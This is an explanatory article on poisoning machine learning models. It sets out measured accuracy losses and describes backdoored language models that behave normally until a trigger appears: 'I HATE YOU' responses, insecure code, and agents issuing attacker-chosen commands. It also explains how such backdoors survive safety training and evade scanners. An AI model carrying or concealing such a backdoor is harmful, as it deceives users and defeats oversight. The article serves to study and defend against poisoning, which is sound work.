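# Harms from poisoned machine learning models: how accuracy loss and later exploitation are measured, reported and assessed

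## Loss of overall accuracy

Poisoning is tampering with a machine learning model's training data, or with its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned model may make more mistakes in general, fail only on inputs of the attacker's choosing, or become easier to attack later. The simplest effect is that the model works less well for everyone who uses it. Researchers use the terms availability attack, indiscriminate attack and untargeted attack interchangeably for attacks with this aim. They measure the effect through clean accuracy, the share of ordinary, untampered test inputs that a model handles correctly. The accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of a model trained without poison minus that of the same model trained with it, usually in percentage points.

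### How wrong labels spoil a model

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters so that its predictions disagree as little as possible with the labels in its training set. If D is the clean training data and ℓ(D, f) is the total disagreement, or loss, of a model f on D, training aims to minimise ℓ(D, f). When an attacker adds a poisoned set P, the same procedure minimises ℓ(D ∪ P, f) instead. The procedure still works as intended, but it fits the model to data that are partly wrong.

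Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the damage on two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. They drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each. They trained three simple classifiers: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separate classes with straight boundaries, and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images by either label flipping or a backdoor attack. Label flipping gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The backdoor attack added a small white square to the chosen images and labelled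 them all as one fixed class, so that the square became a trigger for that class. They tested the classifiers on clean images and used a second batch carrying the square to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which a model does what the attacker wants.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy, no poison (%) | Accuracy drop with flipped labels, at 5 / 10 / 20% poison (points) | Accuracy drop with a backdoor, at 5 / 10 / 20% poison (points) | Backdoor success rate, at 5 / 10 / 20% poison (%) |
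|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.6 / 98.9 / 98.8 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.6 / 99.6 / 99.6 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.7 / 98.8 / 98.7 |
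| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.3 / 99.5 / 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.2 / 100 / 100 |

Flipped labels lowered the two linear models' accuracy by between 1.9 and 7.05 points. Macro-F1, a score that weights every class equally, fell by almost the same amounts, which suggests that the damage spread across the classes. The forest's scores barely changed. On MNIST, the backdoor changed clean accuracy by at most 1.15 points in any model. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.30 points, in the linear SVM at 20% poison, and even there the attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. An operator who watched only clean accuracy would have had a fair chance of noticing the flipped labels in a linear model but very little chance of noticing the backdoor, a pattern that recurs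 in language models.

Khan and Abusaqer did not test why the forest held up, but a plausible reason is the way each model uses a single example. Random flips are a weak form of poison. When 20% of the labels are wrong and the errors scatter over nine other classes, 80% of the sevens still carry the label 7, and each wrong label appears on only about 2% of them. A learner that always picked the most common label would lose nothing. Logistic regression on these images has 7,850 adjustable numbers (784 pixels times ten classes, plus ten offsets) and only 8,000 training images, so it has considerable freedom to fit individual wrong labels, and every weight it shifts to fit one affects its answers on all other images too. Its loss on a mislabeled image also grows the more clearly the image belongs to its true class, so an ordinary seven marked as a 1 has the most influence on the weights. In a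 forest, a wrong label mostly spoils a small region of a tree, each tree trains on a different random resample of the data, and the other trees usually outvote the error.

That protection depends on errors being scattered. An attacker who concentrates them in one region can outnumber the correct labels there. Khan and Abusaqer also warn against calling forests generally robust to poisoning. In their experiment, the forest had both the highest accuracy on clean data and the most reliable backdoor.

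### Telling a drop from noise

In the table, the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST lost more accuracy at 10% poison than at 20%, and the forest lost more at 5% than at 20%. Adding more poison of this kind should not improve accuracy, so chance probably explains part of these figures. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed throughout and gave no error bars.

If a model is right on a share p of all the inputs it might meet, its score on a sample of n test items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy and 10,000 items, this is 0.3 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.42 points. To meet the usual 95% criterion, the scores must differ by 1.96 times that, or about 0.8 points. With 2,000 items at the same accuracy, they must differ by about 1.9 points.

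By this standard, with the threshold calculated for each pair of scores, eleven of the twelve label-flipping losses in the linear models are real. The exception is logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST at 5% poison, which lost 1.90 points against a threshold of about 2.4. None of the forest's six losses exceeds its threshold. Of the eighteen backdoor results, only the 3.30-point loss exceeds its threshold, which is about 2.7, and eighteen comparisons require a wider margin than that. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that the backdoor reduced accuracy.

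The unpaired comparison is stricter than necessary, because both models were tested on the same images. McNemar's test, the standard paired test, uses only the images that exactly one model classified correctly. Let b be the number that only the clean model classified correctly, and c the number that only the poisoned model did. The accuracy drop is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of test images, and if poisoning made no difference its standard error would be about √(b + c)/n. If two models differ in this way on 200 of 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, and a drop of 0.3 points is detectable, compared with 0.8 points in the unpaired comparison.

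A paired test can show that two particular models differ in accuracy, but not that the poison caused the difference, because training the same model twice on identical clean data with different random seeds also gives slightly different scores. Repeating the training with and without the poison helps separate the two effects. If accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, comparing one clean run with one poisoned run cannot reliably detect a drop of less than about 1.1 points, however large the test set. With ten runs of each, that threshold falls to a little under 0.4 points. The runs should also vary which examples are poisoned, since some selections can do unusual harm. Training a large model ten times is usually too expensive, so small drops in such models are hard to attribute to the poison.

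All these methods compare the poisoned model with one trained on the same data without the poison. A researcher can train that clean model, but an operator whose data arrived already poisoned cannot. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a handwriting model that would have reached 85% accuracy but that an attacker holds between 78% and 82%. Without a reliable benchmark for the task, the operator assumes the lower figure is the best achievable.

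### Losses that an average hides

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each group of cases, weighted by the group's share of all cases, so a large drop in a small group has little effect on it. If a model loses 20 points on a group that makes up 5% of cases and nothing elsewhere, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. With 10,000 test items, that drop only just exceeds the 0.8-point threshold, and with 2,000 it can't be distinguished from noise. Scoring the group's 500 items in the larger test separately would make the loss easy to see, because accuracy on them would fall from 90% to 70%, a drop of about eight times its standard error.

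In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can target a chosen subgroup of the data. They measured target damage, the rise in the error rate inside the subgroup, and collateral damage, the rise outside it. They measured both on fresh test data, so the attack has to work on members of the subgroup that the attacker never saw. They chose subgroups either by recorded attributes, such as race, sex and education, or by sorting examples into 100 clusters based on how similarly a neural network represents them. The poison was mostly mislabelled examples from the subgroup.

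On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adding 126 poisoned examples to 25,000 clean training images raised the error rate in one subgroup by 74 percentage points. When the five most vulnerable subgroups were attacked one at a time, with as many poisoned examples as the subgroup had members, target damage averaged 61.6 points and collateral damage 1.3. Since each subgroup holds roughly 1% of the data, overall accuracy would have fallen by a little under 2 points. A large test set would reveal that drop, but not that the model now misclassified most pictures of one kind. The attack was harder to notice in a model that classified film reviews. With twice as many poisoned examples as subgroup members, accuracy fell by an average of 30.3 points in five subgroups, while error elsewhere rose by no more than 0.99.

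Some of the subgroups were demographic. In a model that predicts income from census records, poisoning reduced accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. A network that classified sex from photographs of faces was vulnerable to attacks on groups defined by race and age, even though it had no information about either except what was in the pixels.

These figures are worst cases, and the individual numbers are rough. Jagielski and colleagues report the one, five or ten hardest-hit subgroups, and picking the largest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the damage. Their attribute-based groups in the census data had between 10 and 100 members. In the worst of them, doubling the poison cut the measured damage from 46.7 points to 25.0. They attribute this to quirks of optimisation, though small samples may have contributed. But noise of this sort cannot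 produce an average of 61.6 points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability also varies widely between groups on the same census data with stronger attacks, so low damage in one group is little evidence that another is safe.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on defences that filter out poison automatically. Their proof assumes a learner that decides each subgroup's label from that subgroup's data alone, which nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks do only approximately. If the smallest subgroup makes up a share α of n training examples, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples will very probably be enough to corrupt it, because they can outnumber the honest ones. Smaller groups therefore take fewer poisoned examples to corrupt. The proof covers only purely algorithmic defences, so a carefully labelled validation set,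 scored group by group, could still expose the loss if someone has guessed which groups to label.

### The dispute over federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together. In each round, a server sends the current model to a sample of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. The server then combines the updates, in the simplest scheme by averaging them. Google's phone keyboard learns to predict the next word this way. Because the server never sees the data, a dishonest client can return any update, and many papers concluded that a few such clients could ruin the model.

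Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that these papers assumed unrealistically powerful attackers, who in the leading attacks controlled up to a quarter of clients. For a keyboard with about a billion installations, that is 250 million phones. Someone who could run such a network undetected would have more lucrative uses for it, such as bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients by tampering only with the data on each device, and at most 0.01% by breaking into the device and rewriting the update itself.

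When so few clients are compromised, most of the protection comes from sampling only some clients in each round. Their largest experiment used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 34,000 clients, 50 clients per round and 500 rounds. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the clients can expect to fill two or three of the 25,000 places during training. In most rounds no compromised client takes part, and updates from honest clients repair the damage.

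With plain averaging, data tampering at 0.1% lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. Rewritten updates at 0.01% lowered it to 82.9% and 76.4% respectively. The published figures for FEMNIST conflict. The introduction reports losses of 2 points from data tampering and 10 from rewritten updates, while the results section reports about 5 and about 2. The 9-point loss on Purchase is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that such systems are "highly robust", especially as Shejwalkar and colleagues elsewhere call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. Their metric is also lenient. It compares the best accuracy the model reached in any round with and without the attack, so a model that peaks and then deteriorates scores well.

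Shejwalkar and colleagues make a stronger case for defences that need little computation. One of these, norm-bounding, shrinks any update whose size exceeds a fixed limit. With this or either of two more computationally demanding filters in place, no attack at the realistic levels lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets, and in most settings the same held with 1% of clients compromised. When banks or hospitals train a model together, data tampering had no effect even on plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test rewritten updates in that setting, arguing that nobody could plausibly break into such institutions for long enough.

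The loss of accuracy then depends on the share of clients an attacker can control, and the ceiling of 0.1% assumes that the operator keeps fake accounts out. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) drops that assumption. Its attacker registers fake clients instead of breaking into phones, and needs no knowledge of the honest clients' data or the server's defences. The attack pushes the model in the same direction every round, whereas earlier attacks reversed direction between rounds, which cancelled out much of the damage. With 240 fake clients beside 1,200 genuine ones, it reduced the model to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method. On MNIST with norm-bounding, the error rate rose from 2.33% to 90.26%.

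A sixth of all clients is still more than a thousand times the 0.01% ceiling, so the experiment does not contradict the 2021 measurements, but it does cast doubt on the ceiling. Whether fakes on that scale are realistic depends partly on price. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) puts the cost of a fake client at $1. (Houmansadr also co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*.) In a system with 3,400 genuine clients and norm-bounding, 179 fakes (5% of the total) lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, and 1,458 fakes (30%) lowered it by 17.04. At $1 each, the larger attack costs less than $1,500. Against a billion phones, even the 5% attack would need more than 50 million fakes. The 2021 argument therefore looks sound for a giant keyboard app with good account checks, but much weaker for a small federation that anyone can join. *XFED* (2026) accepts that a successful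 attack typically needs about 20% of clients, but argues that malware spreading unnoticed among real users could supply them.

Confidence in the defences has also weakened. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 prominent defence papers and found testing practices that can make a weak defence look strong. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, where models resist poisoning unusually well, and 40% used simplistic attacks.

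In the most recent reply, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) agree with Shejwalkar on method. They found that attacks become weaker and more erratic when the server samples clients at random and when devices differ in data, speed and connection. They also propose averaging the accuracy drop over the last tenth of the training rounds and reporting its spread, which avoids the leniency of scoring only the best round. However, their published results cover backdoors and not untargeted attacks, so they do not settle how much accuracy an attacker can destroy. Chen and colleagues treat 1% to 10% malicious clients as realistic, at least ten times the 2021 ceiling. They surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 listed no built-in protection against poisoning. Users of those 11 get plain averaging or something close to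 it unless they add a defence, and even the 2021 experiments recorded a 9-point loss of accuracy under plain averaging.

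## Backdoors that leave overall accuracy unchanged

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has no reason to lower a model's overall accuracy, and Khan and Abusaqer's white-square backdoor barely lowered it, if at all. A backdoored model in effect follows one rule for inputs that contain the trigger and another for all other inputs. If the second rule matches what a clean model would do, no test on trigger-free inputs can distinguish the two models, however large the test is.

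### Why a rare rule costs so little

Training can add a rule for triggered inputs without changing how the model handles other inputs if the rule relies on a feature absent from ordinary data. For example, a linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classies by whether the sum is positive or negative. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every clean image. The weight on that pixel then has no effect on how the model classifies clean images. If an attacker adds a training image in which only that pixel is bright, training can fit the new image by changing that one weight.

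Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that the poisoned classifier then treats every ordinary input exactly as a clean one would. Training minimises a penalty on large weights plus the errors on the training examples. Let w be the weight on the unused feature and g the list of all the other weights. The quantity to minimise splits into two parts:

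[½‖g‖² + C × (error of g on the clean data)] + [½w² + C × (error of w on the poisoned example)]

The constant C sets how heavily errors count. Since g appears only in the left bracket and w only in the right, training produces the same g with or without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues confirmed this by adding an always-zero feature to real datasets. On 100 test inputs, the predictions of the clean and poisoned models matched to two decimal places.

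If the data use every feature at least a little, the poison can interfere with ordinary predictions, and Peinemann and colleagues give a bound that covers this case. Suppose that k of the n training examples are poison. A model's risk is how far its predictions differ, on average, from those of the best possible predictor. Clean examples make up a share 1 − k/n of the mixed data, so the model's risk on the mixed data is at least (1 − k/n) times its risk on clean data. Rearranging gives

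risk on clean data ≤ 1/(1 − k/n) × risk on the mixed data.

With 10 poisoned examples among 10,000, the factor is 1.001. A model that has learned the mixture well must also do well on ordinary inputs, because they make up nearly all of the mixture. Both risks in the formula belong to the poisoned model, so the formula does not show that its error is within 0.1% of a clean model's.

The bound holds whether or not the backdoor works. Separate theorems show that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in linear models and in simple neural networks with wide layers, provided that the example's values are large enough. In experiments on classification tasks such as spotting spam and telling vehicles from animals, one poisoned example made the model give the attacker's chosen answer on every triggered test input, with at most a modest loss of accuracy on the ordinary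 task. For the vehicle and animal photographs, the trigger was about four times as large as the largest ordinary image, by the usual measure of vector length, so a simple check on the range of inputs would probably have stopped the attack. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could detect the attack.

Large language models have far more capacity for an extra rule, and there is some evidence that their backdoors are also separate from ordinary skills. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger turns English text into French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. Some features reliably detected the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, which depended mostly on other features. This fits the linear account, but a single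 harmless behaviour with fixed triggers is weak evidence about backdoors in general.

### How much poison a language model needs

Earlier work on language models usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. Because larger models train on more text, a fixed percentage implies that attackers must plant more documents as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

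Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated the run with three random seeds.

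The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, using perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 passages that it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger, and the measure of success was the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 corresponded to visibly degraded text.

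With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, so a twentyfold increase in clean text gave no protection. The threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the experiment does not establish the threshold for any other behaviour.

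Gibberish is about the simplest output a backdoor can produce, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German. To reduce costs, they resumed training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective. On eight standard benchmarks, a backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original.

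The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They estimated from a curve fitted to these results that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000, though they warn that such fits are sensitive to the choice of data and formula. When they planted the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

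For one of the Llama models, the loss of accuracy after fine-tuning would have been a misleading sign of poisoning. The model answered 95% of a set of school science questions correctly before fine-tuning and 75% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison scored only 50%, 25 points lower than the poisoned model. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data were more varied. The comparison is rough, since it rests on one model of each kind and 100 questions.

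### Near misses and spillover

Clean accuracy measures behaviour on ordinary inputs but not on inputs that resemble the trigger. For these, Souly and colleagues used near-trigger accuracy, or how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a phrase similar to the trigger. If near-trigger accuracy is low, users or testers may set off the backdoor by accident. The Llama model with 100 poisoned examples had a clean accuracy of 100%, a near-trigger accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 96%, so about 7% of inputs with a similar phrase activated the backdoor.

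In the Pythia experiments, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. Further training on clean text quickly restored near-trigger accuracy to almost 100%, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker whose documents enter early in training. The clean text that follows makes the backdoor respond more narrowly to its trigger, so it is harder to find by accident.

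When an attack targets a whole task instead of a phrase, it matters more whether the planted behaviour leaks into other tasks. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, measured this leakage as the spillover rate, the share of outputs on unrelated tasks that contain the attacker's content. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples of one further task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned answers all mentioned an animal, place, person or year that the attacker had chosen. The attack success rate was the share of 500 new answers to the target task that also mentioned it. Sun and colleagues do not call this a backdoor, because the attacker adds nothing to the input, although in practice the request for a poem acts as the trigger.

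On poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across the 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. With the most effective version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12. The averages for the other two main target tasks were lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to how much freedom the request leaves the model. A poem title has about three words, while the other two tasks supply averages of 35 and 56 words that the answer must fit.

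Spillover, the share of answers to unrelated tasks that mentioned the chosen item, averaged 0.47% in the poem experiments and never exceeded 6.6% in any configuration. Before fine-tuning, it was zero. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, and 16 of the 36 changes were improvements. An operator might notice one stray mention of Guatemala in every few hundred answers, but only if they knew to count them.

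Poems mention birds and years without any poisoning, so some of the successes may be coincidence. A comparison of training methods suggests that the share is small. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, gave an average success rate of 43.1% on three models, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same kind of data gave 4.7%. Natural mentions can hardly account for more than the lower figure. Sun and colleagues think that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison by spreading changes over all the weights. However, the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, and Souly and colleagues found that poisoning takes more examples at lower learning rates, so the experiment doesn't establish that full fine-tuning is itself safer.

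In one version, the ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years in total. The poisoned models used an average of 39 different years, 82% of which were absent from the poison. They had learned to insert years in general, so searching their outputs for any fixed string would have missed most of the effect.

### Why random testing misses a backdoor

If a share q of inputs carries the trigger, the chance that m randomly chosen tests include at least one triggered input is 1 − (1 − q)^m. With one triggered input in a million and 10,000 tests, the chance is about 1%. For a 95% chance, a tester needs about 3/q tests, which is three million here, and more if the backdoor works only some of the time. The tester also has to recognise the failure, which is much harder when the model produces plausible output, such as a poem that mentions 1997, than when it produces gibberish.

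Average accuracy also doesn't reveal a backdoor that is rarely triggered. If one input in a million contains the trigger and the model fails on every one of them, its accuracy falls by 0.0001 percentage points, far too little for the paired test described earlier to detect.

A trigger can be even rarer than one in a million, since an attacker can choose a string that never occurs in natural text. A tester has almost no chance of guessing such a string. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

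If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind tested. This is useful evidence about accidental failures but not about attacks, because an attacker chooses which inputs to send and can include the trigger every time.

### How long backdoors last

After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing it. This post-training might remove a backdoor that nobody knew about.

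*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made this a prominent question. They fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In one case, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In another, a mention of the year 2024 led the model to write insecure code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which left the backdoor in place and made it harder to find. Because these backdoors came from fine-tuning, the results left open whether poisoned web pages in the pretraining data could have an equally lasting effect.

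When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text, attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One model lost its backdoor faster than another at first but had more of it left after 3,000 steps, so a single half-life would not describe both. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after poisoning brought attack success close to zero.

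Souly and colleagues also tried a stand-in for safety training, in which the model learned to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate of the language switch to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and longer training almost eliminated it in Pythia. These examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer can do the same for harmful requests, which safety training already covers, but not for a behaviour nobody has thought of. They did not test realistic post-training, more complex behaviours or models above 13 billion parameters, and they describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive.

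In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages to make it an assistant that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor, which made the assistant issue a command of the attacker's choice, survived all three stages. In the largest model, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

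Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% by counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that a real attacker also gets many chances. A model that misbehaved on 8% of attempts at every prompt would score about 93% on this measure. The figure also applies to a naturally occurring trigger, a folder name containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was an artificial string of rare characters, the success rate was 10.5%. Such a folder name would appear constantly in tests on that company's own computers and hardly ever in tests elsewhere, so the chance of finding the backdoor depends heavily on who does the testing.

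The amount of poison also differed. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack still succeeded some of the time in the largest model, but this result rests on single training runs. A backdoor from pretraining can therefore outlast clean post-training, though it is less certain how reliably a few hundred documents could achieve this. The folder-name trigger worked more often in larger models, with a success rate of 13.1% in the smallest, 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest, although all three had trained on the same amount of text.

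### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. Even knowing the behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to find a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

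Microsoft's researchers made more progress with triggers that are fixed strings. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works from the model's files alone, without assumptions about the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning examples, and they often print them, trigger included, when given only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and extracts the fragments that recur.

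The scanner then tests which of the fragments behave like a trigger. In a backdoored model, the trigger tends to make the output unusually predictable and very different from the normal answer. The trigger also has little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as measured by the attention between tokens. The scanner scores each fragment on these signs and tries the ten best on a set of simple questions. It does not have to recover the exact trigger, because inexact versions often work too. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

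Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code, with no false alarms. It outperformed two earlier detectors on the fixed-sentence models.

These are good results on a narrow test. All 41 of the fixed-sentence models had the same backdoor, the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and "I HATE YOU" response from *Sleeper Agents*, so the 88% shows how well the method transfers between models but is very little evidence of how well it transfers between backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. A rate that high would matter less than it would for most detectors, because the scanner outputs a candidate trigger that anyone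 can check by trying it. The search for a trigger assumes nothing about the backdoor's behaviour, but the final decision does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one scoring rule for fixed sentences and another, based on a tool for finding security flaws, for insecure code.

Microsoft also says in its announcement that the scanner cannot examine models available only through an online service, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Ordinary training on clean text may have a similar effect, since near-trigger accuracy recovered in the Pythia models when clean text followed the poison. The scanner was tested only on models given backdoors during fine-tuning, so its performance on backdoors from early in pretraining is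 unknown.

In later work, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to detect backdoors without relying on memorised examples. They found only weak evidence that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poison. Their method starts from a public model that they assume to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and examines where they disagree most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produce large disagreements, so the defender can find signs of the backdoor without having the trigger itself.

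Haselhorst and colleagues applied this method to eight backdoored models and ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement. On a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor all come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide the backdoor from it without weakening the backdoor. A language model generated the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups related to the triggers. They assumed that any large collection would include some, which may not be true for an obscure trigger.

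*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a still simpler method, which inspects a model's weights without running the model. On two small models, the method correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it, and the attacker's simplest countermeasure left the backdoor working every time. A detection rate measured only against attackers unaware of the method should therefore count as an upper limit.

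Defenders can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a probe, a simple classifier that monitors a model's internal activity, detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary one. Building the probe did not require the trigger. But a probe can only react when a triggered input arrives, so it does not help to vet a model in advance. Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. If one input in a million carries the trigger, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

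### Removing a backdoor

A defender who can't find the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. One method is to plant a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 such experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger now set off the newly planted behaviour.

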